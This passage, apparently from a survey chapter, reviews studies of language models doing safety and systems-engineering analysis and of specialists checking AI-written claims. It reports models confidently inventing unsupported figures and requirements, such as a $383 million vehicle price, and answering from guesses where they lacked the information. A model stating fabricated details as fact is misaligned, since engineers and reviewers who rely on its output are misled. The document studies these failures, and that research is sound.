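where P is the heater's power, q is the mass of water passing through each second, and c is the heat needed to warm a kilogram of water by one degree. Suppose water enters at 15 °C and the heater warms it by 45 degrees, to 60 °C. If the flow halves and the heater stays on, the rise doubles to 90 degrees, and the water would be heading for 105 °C if it didn't boil first.

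A neighbouring question in the same grid is whether *failing* to open the valve could overheat the water. The correct answer is yes, if the heater stays on, but anyone who reasoned from ChatGPT's sentence would answer no. A false belief about the valve leaves one verdict correct and makes the other wrong, and comprehension in the sense used here requires getting both right.

An overall rating would have hidden the mistake. A marker who recorded only the verdict would have counted the answer as correct, and one who scored it out of ten might well have given a 7, as the physicists often did.

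The mixture of right and wrong was not unusual. Fifty of the 78 answers (64%) contained something correct and useful, and 46 (59%) contained something incorrect, so at least 18 contained both.

### How far to trust the coding

The two analysts wrote the paper and were testing their own method. This might have made them generous, in which case the true error rate is higher. They also expected harder systems to produce worse answers and could tell from the questions which systems were harder, so they may have marked those answers more harshly. Independent markers would have removed both concerns.

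The analysts' agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, but they calculated it after meeting to discuss their codes, when each was free to change them. The figure therefore doesn't establish that two people working independently would have coded the answers alike. Hedging words caused much of the difficulty. ChatGPT had written that the heater and the surrounding air "primarily" determine the tank's temperature, and the analysts had to decide whether that was loose or false. They settled on false because it neglects the incoming water. They left out the 148 words, out of 9,404, that one analyst still called useful and the other incorrect.

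A vaguer description can also make a model look worse than it is. Diemert and Weber deliberately left some assumptions unstated to see what ChatGPT would do. If it filled a gap differently from the analysts, they could mark its answer wrong even though the answer contradicted nothing in the description. Descriptions of bigger systems have more gaps, so this may account for part of the rise in errors. Gaps in the description don't account for the wrong answer about the valve, since cold water cools a hot tank however the pipes are arranged.

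The authors chose the heater as a toy example partly because ordinary words like "tank" and "valve" are common in training data. They expected ChatGPT to do worse on a real system, with more parts and rarer vocabulary. They also report that reading ChatGPT's explanations, even the wrong ones, gave them ideas of their own. That is a fair reason to use a model for brainstorming, but ideas that analysts have while reading a wrong explanation are evidence of the analysts' comprehension, not the model's.

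### A second study from 2023

In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to apply STPA to automatic emergency braking in cars and to a system that adjusts electricity demand. They compared the results with analyses that other experts had already published. The heater study had no such analyses for comparison.

When they gave ChatGPT only the names of the braking system and the method, it missed two of the four unsafe control actions in the experts' example: braking when there is no risk of collision, and braking for too long or too short a time. In both cases the brakes work but act at the wrong time. ChatGPT had the headings of STPA right but filled them largely with component faults, the kind of failure that older methods look for. Under unsafe control actions, it listed a sensor failing to detect an obstacle, a wrong classification,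 a slow decision and brakes failing to activate. Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found much the same when ChatGPT and Gemini worked alone. The models did not use systems thinking or follow up on their own earlier outputs.

When Qi and colleagues led ChatGPT through the steps one at a time, it found everything in the experts' lists and more. It did best when experts analysed each output before asking the next question, though that result was partly the experts' own work.

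The two studies seem to conflict on the effect of complexity. Qi and colleagues found that it had no significant effect on either the number or the proportion of correct unsafe control actions. Their groups were small (5, 19 and 30 control actions), but the intervals they report make a fall of more than about nine percentage points in the proportion correct unlikely. A likelier explanation than sample size is that they asked for lists. A model writing a list can leave out whatever it cannot work out, while Diemert and Weber's questions required ChatGPT to give an answer for every combination. In Qi and colleagues' study, ChatGPT had also drawn the braking diagrams at all three levels of complexity, so the "complex" system contained only what ChatGPT had put in it.

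### Newer models on systems described in detail

Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the *STPA Handbook*'s diagram of an aircraft's wheel brakes and a list of losses and hazards. They used Diemert and Weber's three labels but applied them to whole items. Annotators familiar with STPA rated 39 of 50 unsafe control actions and 49 of 50 loss scenarios correct and useful.

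The 98% score for loss scenarios is too high. The list of hazards included some that the handbook uses to illustrate other systems, and 22 of the 50 scenarios were about those. One reads, in full, "Satellite communication error prevents scientific data collection." The annotators approved all 22. Raeisdanaei and colleagues defend this on the ground that a scenario may link directly to a hazard without going through an unsafe control action. But their prompt asked for scenarios of the system in the diagram, and they define a scenario as incorrect if it does not pertain to the system or its environment. Without those 22, the score is 27 out of 50. The testers put the satellite in the prompt, so the model's mistake is more excusable than that of the annotators, who were supposed to be checking the scenarios against a set of aircraft brakes.

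This is a nearly pure case of experts approving ungrounded claims. Each scenario is a sensible thing to say about satellites.

*Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (Chen and Fleming, 2026) tested an earlier stage of the analysis, identifying a system's components from a document. The test used 100 patents and four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With a single request, the models found about 66% of the components, and about 57% of the items they listed were correct. Four differently worded requests, followed by four rounds of checking against the document, raised these figures to 81% and 74%. Most of the remaining false items were duplicates, such as a "front radar" listed again as an "obstacle detection sensor", and invented components were rare. The omissions are more serious, because an analysis that leaves out a sensor also misses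 everything that could go wrong with it.

Software can at least stop a model from skipping combinations. The tool that Tetteh and colleagues built creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action, and the model has to fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. Even so, GPT-4o produced an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. They measured coverage by searching for keywords, which can't show whether Claude was more thorough or just less selective.

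The largest and most recent test is *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which uses 3,000 cases from industrial car projects, all about a vehicle that produces drive force when it shouldn't. Each case gives the manoeuvre, road layout, weather, visibility, speeds and positions. Nine models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, described what could happen and then rated the risk under ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard. Under this standard, engineers rate how likely the situation is, how severe the harm would be, and how easily the driver or others could avoid it. A fixed table turns the three ratings into a class, from QM (ordinary quality management is enough) through A, B and C to D, the strictest.

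The models mostly scored above 0.9 out of 1 for naming who was in danger, but none scored above 0.200 for matching the experts' account of the causes. Another language model did the scoring, after Wu and colleagues had checked its scores against those of certified engineers. The best macro-F1 for the risk class was 0.261. Macro-F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, weights every class equally, and has a maximum of 1. A few hand-written rules, based on things like the difference in speed between the two vehicles, scored 0.171 and beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. The rules beat 13 of the 18 at classifying how avoidable the harm was.

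Asking the models to write out their reasoning first made their classifications worse and more dangerous. The share of cases in classes A to C that they rated QM, meaning the hazard needs no special safety measures, rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. An engineer reading one of those answers would have seen an explanation supporting the wrong rating.

Some of the low scores may be undeserved. In one of the paper's examples of a model omitting context, a car travelling at 40 km/h on an urban road is 33 m behind a slower one. The experts' text says the car is going downhill, and Wu and colleagues criticize the model for a more generic description. But the scenario as printed doesn't mention a hill, so the model had no information about one. The model did omit the 33 m distance given in the scenario, and it described the road as straight without any basis in the scenario.

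## Engineering documents that resembled an expert's

When a description leaves something out, a model can point to the gap or fill it with something plausible. This matters a great deal in systems engineering, the discipline that coordinates the specialists on a large project, because everything designed later depends on its early documents. In *Trust at Your Own Peril*, Topcu, Husain and colleagues (2025) had three models write parts of such documents and compared the results with a version by human experts. The best set of model-written text scored 0.99 out of 1 on an automatic measure of resemblance to the experts' version. The same set listed the price of one unmanned vehicle as $383 million, while the experts listed it as $0.6 million.

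### Fifty-two passages about Bulldog

Bulldog is a fictional ground vehicle that finds and deals with threats such as landmines. Staff at the US Defense Acquisition University invented it to teach systems engineering, and a team of engineers wrote the seven or eight documents that make up the case. Topcu and colleagues divided these into 52 passages of a paragraph or two and wrote a prompt for each, asking for an equivalent passage.

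They gave the prompts to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and a version of Claude, which newer models have since replaced. Every prompt included the same background text, which described the vehicle's purpose and three missions. In one mission, Bulldog keeps a laser on an enemy vehicle for 5 to 10 seconds so that an AC-130, a heavily armed aircraft, can set up an attack. In another, it crosses a minefield by finding the mines and steering around them. In the third, it destroys an armoured vehicle with its own weapons. The text contained no prices, temperatures, distances or repair times.

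Three models each received three prompt configurations, producing nine sets of documents. The first configuration asked for the passage with little guidance. The second said more about the content, for example by requesting a short rationale. The third added a length limit that matched the expert's passage.

### What MAUVE measures

The measure of resemblance was MAUVE, which Pillutla and colleagues introduced in 2021 to compare two collections of text. A language model turns each passage into a list of numbers, with similar passages getting similar numbers. The method then sorts the passages into clusters and records what share of each collection falls into each cluster. P denotes the experts' shares and Q denotes the model's.

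The calculation uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two distributions P and R is

KL(P ‖ R) = Σ P(i) log [P(i) / R(i)]

where i runs over the clusters. It is 0 when the distributions are identical, and it grows when P has many passages in clusters where R has few. MAUVE compares both P and Q with a blend of the two, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the pair of numbers exp(−c KL(Q ‖ R)) and exp(−c KL(P ‖ R)), with c a positive constant, traces a curve. The score is the area under that curve. It is 1 if the distributions match and close to 0 if they hardly overlap. A model loses points for writing kinds of passage that the experts didn't write, and also for failing to write kinds that they did.

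No step in this calculation checks a fact about Bulldog. Changing $0.6 million to $383 million would barely alter the numbers that represent a passage. Because MAUVE compares collections of passages, shuffling the 52 answers would not change the score, even if the price ended up under rail transport and the mines under fuel.

| Prompt configuration | Claude | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
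| Little guidance | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| More about content | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 0.0000 |
| Length limit added | 0.9932 | 0.9749 | 0.9137 |

Almost all of the rise came with the length limit, when Claude went from 0.0003 to 0.9932 without receiving any new information about the vehicle. Topcu and colleagues liken the final configuration to having an expert direct the model, since only an expert knows beforehand what the passage should look like. That comparison seems generous, because they took the limits from the finished answers, and an engineer starting a new document has none to measure.

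The order of the three high scores means little because Topcu and colleagues had 52 passages, and they say that MAUVE needs at least 50 and preferably well over 100.

### Requirements fixed too early

The team chose the highest-scoring set, the passages Claude wrote under the length limit, for a close reading. Two people independently compared these passages with the experts', a third combined their findings into three failure modes, and the team then looked for counterexamples. The two readers knew a model had written the passages, which may have made them quicker to find fault.

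The examples come from a capability description document, which states what users need before anyone chooses a design. Engineers later derive exact requirements from it. Over half of 35 prompts of this kind produced premature requirements, usually "shall" statements with limits that had no basis in the prompt.

In response to a prompt for the "environmental" attribute, Claude wrote that Bulldog must operate between −20 and +60 °C and in sandstorms, rain, snow and fog. The experts had written that it must comply with US environmental regulations and with the treaties the country has signed. The missing facts were where the vehicle would operate and which standard or analysis set its temperature limits. Claude supplied a range that would look normal on many data sheets. Nobody chose that range for the vehicle, and if nobody questions it, engineers may reject a good battery for not meeting it.

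This example is weaker than it looks, because the prompt didn't specify whether "environmental" referred to pollution law or to the weather. Topcu and colleagues concede that the prompt was vague and that weather fits the US defence department's use of the term. The word "shall" doesn't distinguish the two authors either, since the experts also used it, such as when they set the price.

Their example about sharing data is better. The experts required Bulldog to pass on target data within 10 seconds, to contact the AC-130 within 10 seconds, and to stay connected to its operator more than 98% of the time. Claude required Bulldog to exchange data with at least one unmanned aircraft over 10 km, with a goal of 50 km, but neither distance had a source. Claude left out the AC-130, although its background text named the aircraft and gave the relevant time, the 5 to 10 seconds in which the laser had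 to stay on target.

### Numbers without support

Claude's prices are the most obvious failure. For one vehicle, the experts gave a maximum acceptable price of $0.60 million and a goal of $0.50 million, while Claude gave $383 million and $351 million. Topcu and colleagues point out that an M1 Abrams tank costs about $15 million and that Claude's figure exceeds the price of an F-35 fighter.

Another prompt was about the total cost of ownership, meaning the cost of buying and running the whole fleet. The experts put it at no more than $3,500 million over 15 years. Claude's figure was no more than $25 million over about five years, which is roughly a fifteenth of the cost of a single vehicle in the fleet.

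Each prompt ran separately, so Claude couldn't have noticed that its two answers conflicted. But an engineer with even a rough idea of the vehicle's price would have relied on it both times. The two answers suggest that Claude had no stable estimate of the price, though one run of each prompt isn't enough to establish how much its figures varied.

The model had no data on cost or fleet size. It supplied figures anyway, in the correct format down to the fiscal year of the dollars, and added that the price would allow "maximum procurement". The experts' passage doesn't show how its $0.60 million figure was derived either. A reader could tell the two passages apart only by knowing roughly what such vehicles cost.

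Most specialists would notice a robot priced higher than a fighter jet, but they are more likely to miss the temperature range of −20 to +60 °C. Topcu and colleagues warn that these failures could be hard to detect, but they didn't test this by giving the passages to engineers who had not seen the experts' version. The high resemblance score came from a machine, so it doesn't show that experts approved of the passages.

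### More than anyone asked for

The remaining failure mode is overspecification, in which the model adds expectations that are broadly relevant to such systems but that this one doesn't need. Asked for a logistics target, the experts chose operational availability, the share of time for which the vehicle is ready to use. They required more than 0.80 and gave a formula:

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR + MLDT)

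MTBF is the mean time between failures, MTTR the mean time to repair, and MLDT the mean delay while waiting for parts and supplies. Claude required 96 hours of operation without fresh supplies, with a goal of 336 hours. It mentioned all three quantities from the experts' formula in its rationale, but didn't connect them in the requirement. A vehicle that ran for 96 hours, broke down, and then spent 48 hours waiting for parts and repairs would meet Claude's minimum, but its availability would be only 96 / 144, or 0.67, which fails the experts' test.

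In this small but clear case, Claude had the vocabulary but did not use the relation between the terms. The missing facts were how often Bulldog would fail and how quickly the army could repair it. The experts' formula leaves room for both, but Claude gave a figure of 96 hours without knowing either.

Claude's answer on force protection was even more generic. For Bulldog, force protection means finding mines, and the experts required it to detect more than 95% of them. Claude's passage requires the vehicle to protect soldiers, civilians, infrastructure and information from enemy attack, terrorism, accidents, natural disasters and disease, includes "continuity of government and services" in the goal, and doesn't mention mines. No test could confirm that a ground vehicle had achieved this. The background text had described the minefield mission, but Claude again wrote something that would suit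 almost any defence project.

### Where the model matched the experts

Claude was good at following format instructions and summarising the vehicle's general purpose. It gave a minimum and a goal where the prompt asked for them. In a paragraph on how Bulldog would help a commander in future battles, the experts stressed battlefield awareness and keeping soldiers away from danger, while Claude stressed autonomy and smaller forces. Topcu and colleagues considered both paragraphs passable. Expert and model text are easy to confuse, and the paper once prints the experts' paragraph under a caption that attributes it to a model.

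The experts had asked for a vehicle that fits in a standard shipping container. Claude listed ships, trucks, trains, the C-17 transport aircraft and the CH-53K helicopter, which would carry Bulldog in a sling. Topcu and colleagues also liked this passage, reading it as a useful suggestion that could prompt designers to think about vibration and shocks. But Claude wrote that the vehicle "must" be transportable in these ways, and a helicopter sling limits its weight. By the standard they applied to the temperature range, this was also a premature requirement, so whether a detail counted as helpful or unsupported evidently depended on the reader.

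A writer could achieve each of these successes using the background text and a general knowledge of military prose. Topcu and colleagues say none required expertise in systems engineering.

### Estimating before the data exist

Human engineers also make estimates before they have good data, because a project needs a budget before it has a design. The experts' own document contains many of these early estimates. Topcu and colleagues accept that people often confuse needs with requirements and estimate poorly, but argue that these are novices' mistakes. They had no novices write the passages, so this is a judgement from experience.

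An early estimate does less harm when its author labels it as an estimate and records its source. *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (2026) states the professional rule that every design decision must be traceable and justified. An engineer who writes "about $0.6 million, based on two similar vehicles" lets colleagues check the figure and revise it when a third similar vehicle is available for comparison.

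The prompts made that kind of answer unlikely. Topcu and colleagues demanded a specific minimum and goal, told the model to write as an engineer with over 30 years' experience, and supplied no cost data. The Bulldog case includes a market research report on existing platforms, but they left it out of the background text. They also banned phrases such as "as an AI language model", which models of that period often used to introduce a refusal or a warning. They found it worrying that Claude gave no warning about its prices, but their ban had discouraged the usual form of warning. A fairer test would have supplied the market report or explicitly allowed the model to answer that it didn't have enough information.

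This defence explains the temperature range and the 96 hours quite well, but not the omission of the AC-130 and the mines, which were in the prompt, or a price that general knowledge should have ruled out.

The problem also occurs with real systems. Staron's *Can You Trust GPT with Your System Design?* describes a study in which 14 software engineers questioned GPT about the Hadoop Distributed File System, which is widely used to store data across many computers. Its documentation is public, so the model could have learned the details in training. GPT recalled a moderate share of the correct information but mixed in many false claims, and it did worse when the engineers asked why the designers had chosen a solution.

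### Whether models of late 2026 still guess

Topcu and colleagues expected later models to keep making unsupported estimates and overspecifying. They thought it would be a significant improvement if models could at least flag gaps in their knowledge. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of roughly this ability, with factual questions on subjects including law, health, engineering and software that a model may decline to answer. Jackson and colleagues work for Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently of the companies that make them.

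The firm publishes what it calls a hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. It excludes correct answers, so it differs from the share of all answers that are wrong. It only approximates the number of guesses, because a lucky guess counts as correct, while a fact the model has firmly but wrongly memorised counts as a guess.

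The rate differs greatly between leading models. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

A model that answers more questions correctly can still be riskier to consult. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 11% of the rest, or about 5% of all the questions. Opus 5.5 had a net score (correct answers minus incorrect ones) of 48 and gave wrong answers to 50% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, which implies that it got about 65% of all the questions right and 17% wrong. Leaving partial answers aside, about one in five of Opus's answers was wrong, compared with about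 one in fourteen of Carbon's.

Newer models don't necessarily guess less. GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had a rate of 50%, and Argon, which has the lowest rate of the four, is older than Carbon. Testing may partly explain this. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that tests which reward correct answers and don't penalise wrong ones encourage companies to build models that attempt every question. When the firm launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. The leading models now do much better, even though the questions are harder because Artificial Analysis (2026) removed those that had become too easy. Because the questions changed, rates from before October 2026 aren't comparable with these.

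The models in these tests answer from memory, without a document to consult, so a rate of 59% doesn't mean that GPT-6.2 Astra would invent 59% of the details missing from a specification. The questions in AA-Omniscience also have recorded answers that a model might have learned, while Bulldog has no real price to learn because nobody has ever built one. The results do show that some current models still tend to answer when they should decline, and that developers can train a model to do this much less often.

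### When the data are supplied

Several tests give models the data they need, so generic answers can't be blamed on missing data. One is GDP.pdf, a benchmark from the data company Surge AI, in which models answer questions about 100 professional documents totalling 4,592 pages. A model passes a task only if its answer meets every criterion experts set for that task. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 33.2% of the tasks.

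That figure sounds worse than it is because a document must meet every criterion to pass, and there are 1,275 criteria, or about 13 per document. A model that met each of 13 criteria 92% of the time, independently, would pass only about a third of the tasks. But in engineering, the 8% it misses may include a critical limit, and a reader who sees 12 correct statements has little reason to suspect that the thirteenth is wrong.

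In *EngDesign*, a benchmark of engineering design tasks, the prompts state limits such as strength, performance and budget. *Toward Engineering AGI* (2025) examined the failures of three models that are now old (o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). Broken constraints and gaps in engineering knowledge together accounted for roughly 55–67% of the failures, and arithmetic errors for at most 9%. A design that breaks a stated limit resembles Claude's passage about sharing data, because in both cases the prompt contained the fact the answer needed.

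Checking requirements that somebody else has written is a more modest task, and Topcu and colleagues considered it more suitable for a general model. But in a 2024 study cited by *MARQ* (2026), only 41–61% of the conflicts, ambiguities and inconsistencies that GPT-4 reported among requirements were real. *MARQ* presents a tool that adds systems engineering knowledge to whichever model the user chooses. The paper cites another study, which concluded that such additions are more likely to help than waiting for newer models.

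*LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models* (October 2026) had AI agents use experimental data to model physical systems in Modelica, a language that describes machines by their equations. An agent had to adjust its model until the simulation matched the data to within the measurement noise, and the evaluators then tested the model on an experiment the agent hadn't used. Of 138 runs on synthetic data, 80 succeeded. Eleven broke the rules for a valid submission, and two delivered a model without its fitted values.

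Only six of the remaining 45 runs matched their own data and then failed on the new experiment. In the other 39, the agent stopped while its simulation still disagreed with the data it was fitting, typically by 3.6 times the noise. These agents didn't lack information about the system, and comparing the simulation with the data would have exposed the error. Each of the 39 runs came from a language model that had fitted the data to the noise level on another task. The study attributes the recurring error to the goal the agents set for their fitting, not to the particular language model.

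## Specialists checking AI claims in their own fields

An engineer who plots a simulation against its data can see when the fit is poor. Most sentences in a research report cannot be checked this way, so a specialist has to judge them from memory or read the sources. Researchers can measure how well specialists do this by mixing in sentences that the researchers already know to be true or false.

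In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had specialists check claims in their own fields from "deep research" reports, the long surveys that AI agents write after searching the web. Specialists working alone judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. After three rounds of reviewing evidence from AI checkers, they judged 90.9% correctly. Both figures depend heavily on how the team built the test.

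### The hidden claims

The specialists were PhD students in fields such as control theory, environmental engineering and public health, and each had published at least one first-author paper in their field. Each wrote six research questions from their own specialty. Three AI systems wrote reports on these questions, and each specialist picked the three reports they felt most confident judging. The test covered 15 reports, so the results come from about five people.

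A report can contain hundreds of claims, and a hard claim can take hours to check, so the team sampled about 40 sentences per report. They favoured sentences that mattered most to the argument and those that an automatic checker flagged as doubtful. The specialists had good reason to be careful, because they knew they had to pass hidden tests to be paid in full.

Of the 621 sentences, 143 were the team's known-answer claims. The team made each of 120 claims by inserting an error into a real sentence, using kinds of error that such systems had made in a pilot study. One altered sentence swapped the findings of two papers on antibiotic resistance. Another changed the frequency of resistance genes (ARGs) from "about one ARG per 1,000 bacterial cells" to one in every 300. A third called persistence the main factor in language learners' listening scores, when the original sentence had called it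 one of several. The other 23 claims were controls, narrow statements that the team had confirmed against their citations.

The altered sentences are good examples of ungrounded claims, since only the studies themselves show that they're wrong.

### What a score of 60.8% is worth

Marking every hidden claim "unsupported" without reading it would have been right for 120 of the 143 claims, or 83.9%. That is 23 percentage points better than the specialists did alone, and nearly as good as they did after two rounds of help. Accuracy is a poor guide here because rejecting everything provides no information about any particular claim.

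A better measure is the likelihood ratio, or how much more often the specialists approved a sound claim than a false one. The overall score is enough to put a limit on it. The specialists were right about 87 claims. If they approved s of the 23 sound ones, they must have rejected 87 − s of the false ones and approved the other 33 + s. The ratio is then

(s / 23) / [(33 + s) / 120]

The specialists approved between 28% and 47% of the false claims, and their approval multiplied the odds that a claim was sound by at most 2.1. This factor increases with the number of sound claims they approved, so it is highest if they approved all 23, along with 56 of the false ones.

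The same calculation for the final round, when the specialists were right about 130 claims, gives a multiplier of at least 9.2. According to the finished benchmark, about 73% of the ordinary sentences in the test were supported. Starting from that 73%, approval by an unaided specialist would raise the probability that a sentence is supported to at most 85%, and approval after the final round would raise it to at least 96%.

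The starting score was also low partly because five out of six sentences in the set were false, and specialists who expect most sentences in a report to be true will do badly on such a set. If they made no mistakes on the controls, the same specialists would have scored about 87% on a set with the ordinary rate of errors, but they would still have missed nearly half of those errors.

### Three rounds with an AI checker

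In each later round, an AI checker searched the literature and gave its own verdict on every claim, with reasons. When the checker disagreed with the current verdict, the specialist compared the two explanations and decided which had better support. The specialists didn't know how good each checker was, and the team warned them that both the checker and their own earlier verdicts could be wrong.

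| Round | AI checker | Hidden claims judged correctly | Claims needing a specialist's attention | Share of specialists' total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | None | 87 (60.8%) | 621 | 65.5% |
| First audit | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 115 (80.4%) | 361 | 21.1% |
| Second audit | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 122 (85.3%) | 247 | 7.7% |
| Third audit | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 130 (90.9%) | 182 | 5.7% |

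The improvement is hard to interpret because the specialists saw the same claims each time. People often notice on a second reading what they missed on the first, and the three audits increased the time the specialists spent by about half. Huang and colleagues report no control group that reread its own verdicts without a checker, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from rereading.

The breakdown of the first audit gives some evidence that the specialists used real judgement. The specialist and the checker disagreed on 63 hidden claims, and the specialist had initially been wrong about 40 of them. Always deferring to the checker would have given the right answer on those 40, or 63%. The specialists got 51 right, or 81%, by accepting 32 of the 40 valid corrections and holding firm on 19 of the 23 claims where the checker was wrong. However, because most disputes came from the specialists'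 own mistakes, being told that a claim was disputed was a strong hint, and a control group given only that hint might have improved too.

There were also 16 claims that the specialist and the checker both got wrong. These errors remained because a claim came back for review only if the two disagreed. This procedure can catch a shared error only if a better checker disagrees with the specialist.

Older test sets seem to contain many errors of this sort. DeepFact-Eval disagreed with 90 of 200 labels that experts had given in ExpertQA, a collection of AI answers to questions that experts wrote. The team gave 30 of the disputed sentences to other experts, who saw neither the old label nor the checker's verdict, and they sided with the checker on 28. One sentence that had passed as definitely correct stated that an in-memory database doesn't save data to disk. Many do. (The new experts could use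 language models while checking, so their verdicts weren't entirely independent of AI.)

Adding a second specialist, the usual remedy, didn't help much in the pilot study. Someone who worked on training language models was slower and less accurate when judging a report on retrieval, a neighbouring topic. Second readers whose expertise was even slightly mismatched often deferred to the first, which raised agreement but not accuracy.

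### Programmers and teachers

An earlier study found similar lapses among programmers. For *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2024, first released in 2023), Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues tested the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, on 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. They found incorrect information in 52% of its answers. They then showed answers by ChatGPT and by people to 12 programmers, who overlooked the misinformation in ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time.

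The participants mostly preferred the human answers but chose ChatGPT's 35% of the time. When they preferred a wrong answer, they said they did so because it was thorough and well written. Even if these programmers had approved every correct answer, their approval would have multiplied the odds that an answer was correct by at most 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6.

The 52% figure describes a model several generations old and shouldn't be applied to current ones. The 39% figure measures readers, so it may be less outdated, although newer models make different mistakes. The researchers also had trouble finding the errors. When two of them first labelled 20 answers separately, sentence by sentence, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.45, and they had to revise their definitions before continuing.

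Neither study separates missed errors from false alarms, which an exact ratio requires. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) does, though its subject was teaching videos. The team recruited 12 people with teaching experience to review an AI judge's scores for 12 videos on physics, biology, mathematics and computer science. The judge had rated each video from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, including factual accuracy and pacing. The team secretly changed some scores by at least two points, and 26 of these planted errors were usable. The reviewers saw each score with a rationale and rated their agreement with it, also from 1 to 5.

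Counting an agreement of 1 or 2 as a rejection, the reviewers caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the correct scores. They therefore let through 90% of the correct scores and 56% of the wrong ones, and their approval multiplied the odds of correctness by

0.90 / 0.56 ≈ 1.6

If 80% of a judge's scores are correct, a score that these reviewers approve has about an 87% chance of being correct. A rejection multiplies the odds by 0.10 / 0.44, or 0.23, which lowers the probability to 48%. Nearly half of the rejected scores would therefore be correct, because the judge gives four times as many correct scores as incorrect ones.

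The reviewers caught larger errors more often, flagging 29% of scores that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. If the false alarm rate was the same for all error sizes, the multiplier rises from about 1.3 for two-point errors to 2.0 for four-point errors. A neutral rating of 3 counted as approval, which is harsh on reviewers who were unsure.

These figures may not apply to chip manuals. Choosing between a 2 and a 4 for a video's pacing is partly a matter of taste, and when the reviewers scored the videos without the AI, their agreement was only 0.38 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa. One researcher settled the correct scores after seeing the AI's comments. On the other hand, Dong and colleagues left out planted errors that reviewers would have needed outside knowledge to spot, which are probably harder to catch.

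One mistake that nobody had planted was of that kind. A video on meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, stated that DNA is copied during a stage called prophase I, but cells copy it before meiosis begins. All 12 reviewers accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one remarked that they didn't know enough biology to judge. The AI judge flagged the error.

After seeing the judge's genuine scores, the reviewers came closer to the reference scores, and their alpha rose to 0.50. The paper treats the rise as independent evidence that the tool helps. It's weak evidence, because 12 people who have just read the same commentary will tend to converge whether or not the commentary is right.

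### Engineers who solved the problem first

For *EngTrace*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2026) wrote 150 small programs, or templates, that generate engineering problems with worked solutions. One produces problems on the volume of a chemical reactor, for example. Because the program computes every intermediate quantity, anyone checking an answer knows the correct value of each.

Fifteen engineers, three from each of five branches, examined 300 solutions by models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They labelled every step and decided whether the final answer was right. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa for more than two judges, was 0.78 for individual steps and 0.97 for final answers. Steps take more judgement because they may follow a different but valid route, while a final answer is usually a number that can be compared with the correct one.

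Before using the templates, the team also tested the engineers reviewing them by mixing 20 faulty templates among the 150. Three engineers from the relevant branch reviewed each template, and they had to solve an example by hand before they could see the worked solution. All three reviewers rejected every faulty template.

In the same round, the engineers approved about 90% of the ordinary templates, and some of their rejections were justified. A perfect record on only 20 distinct defects is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 14%. Even at that miss rate, an engineer's approval would multiply the odds that a template was sound by at least 6.

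An engineer who solves the problem first has an answer that the model's text can't have influenced. That answer can also be wrong, as 45 of 504 comparable hand calculations differed from the template's value by more than 1%. But a difference between the two answers shows where to check both. Someone who only reads a solution gets no such warning, and will tend to accept it if each line resembles the one they expected.

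A solution can also reach the correct answer despite an incorrect step. The engineers found 178 incorrect steps, nearly all calculation errors, in those of the 300 solutions that had correct answers. The problem persists in newer models. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 98.7% on final answers, but an automatic check flagged at least one faulty calculation in 14.3% of its correct solutions. Engineers reviewed flags from all the models tested and found that about nine in ten were real errors.

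Misstated rules are harder to find than bad arithmetic. Gull and colleagues altered 60 sound solutions so that each stated a criterion, rule or formula wrongly, without changing any digits. Their numerical checks caught none of these, and four language models acting as judges caught at most about a third.

### Knowing what to look for

The specialists in *DeepFact* approved many false sentences even though they judged them one at a time. They had no worked solution and had to find the relevant paper and read it closely. An AI system had produced one false sentence unaided, reporting that a 2024 trial found 75% of American participants preferred an injection to daily pills for preventing HIV. The trial was still running, and the press release cited as the source didn't mention it. Readers could discover the error by opening the press release, but those who trusted the citation would have no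 reason to.

Even scientists reading AI answers about their own papers overlook errors. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists and engineers with 10 to 45 years of research experience to question an AI system about their own papers. The system used Mixtral, an old and fairly small model. The participants first commented freely on its answers, then reviewed them again using a checklist of common errors.

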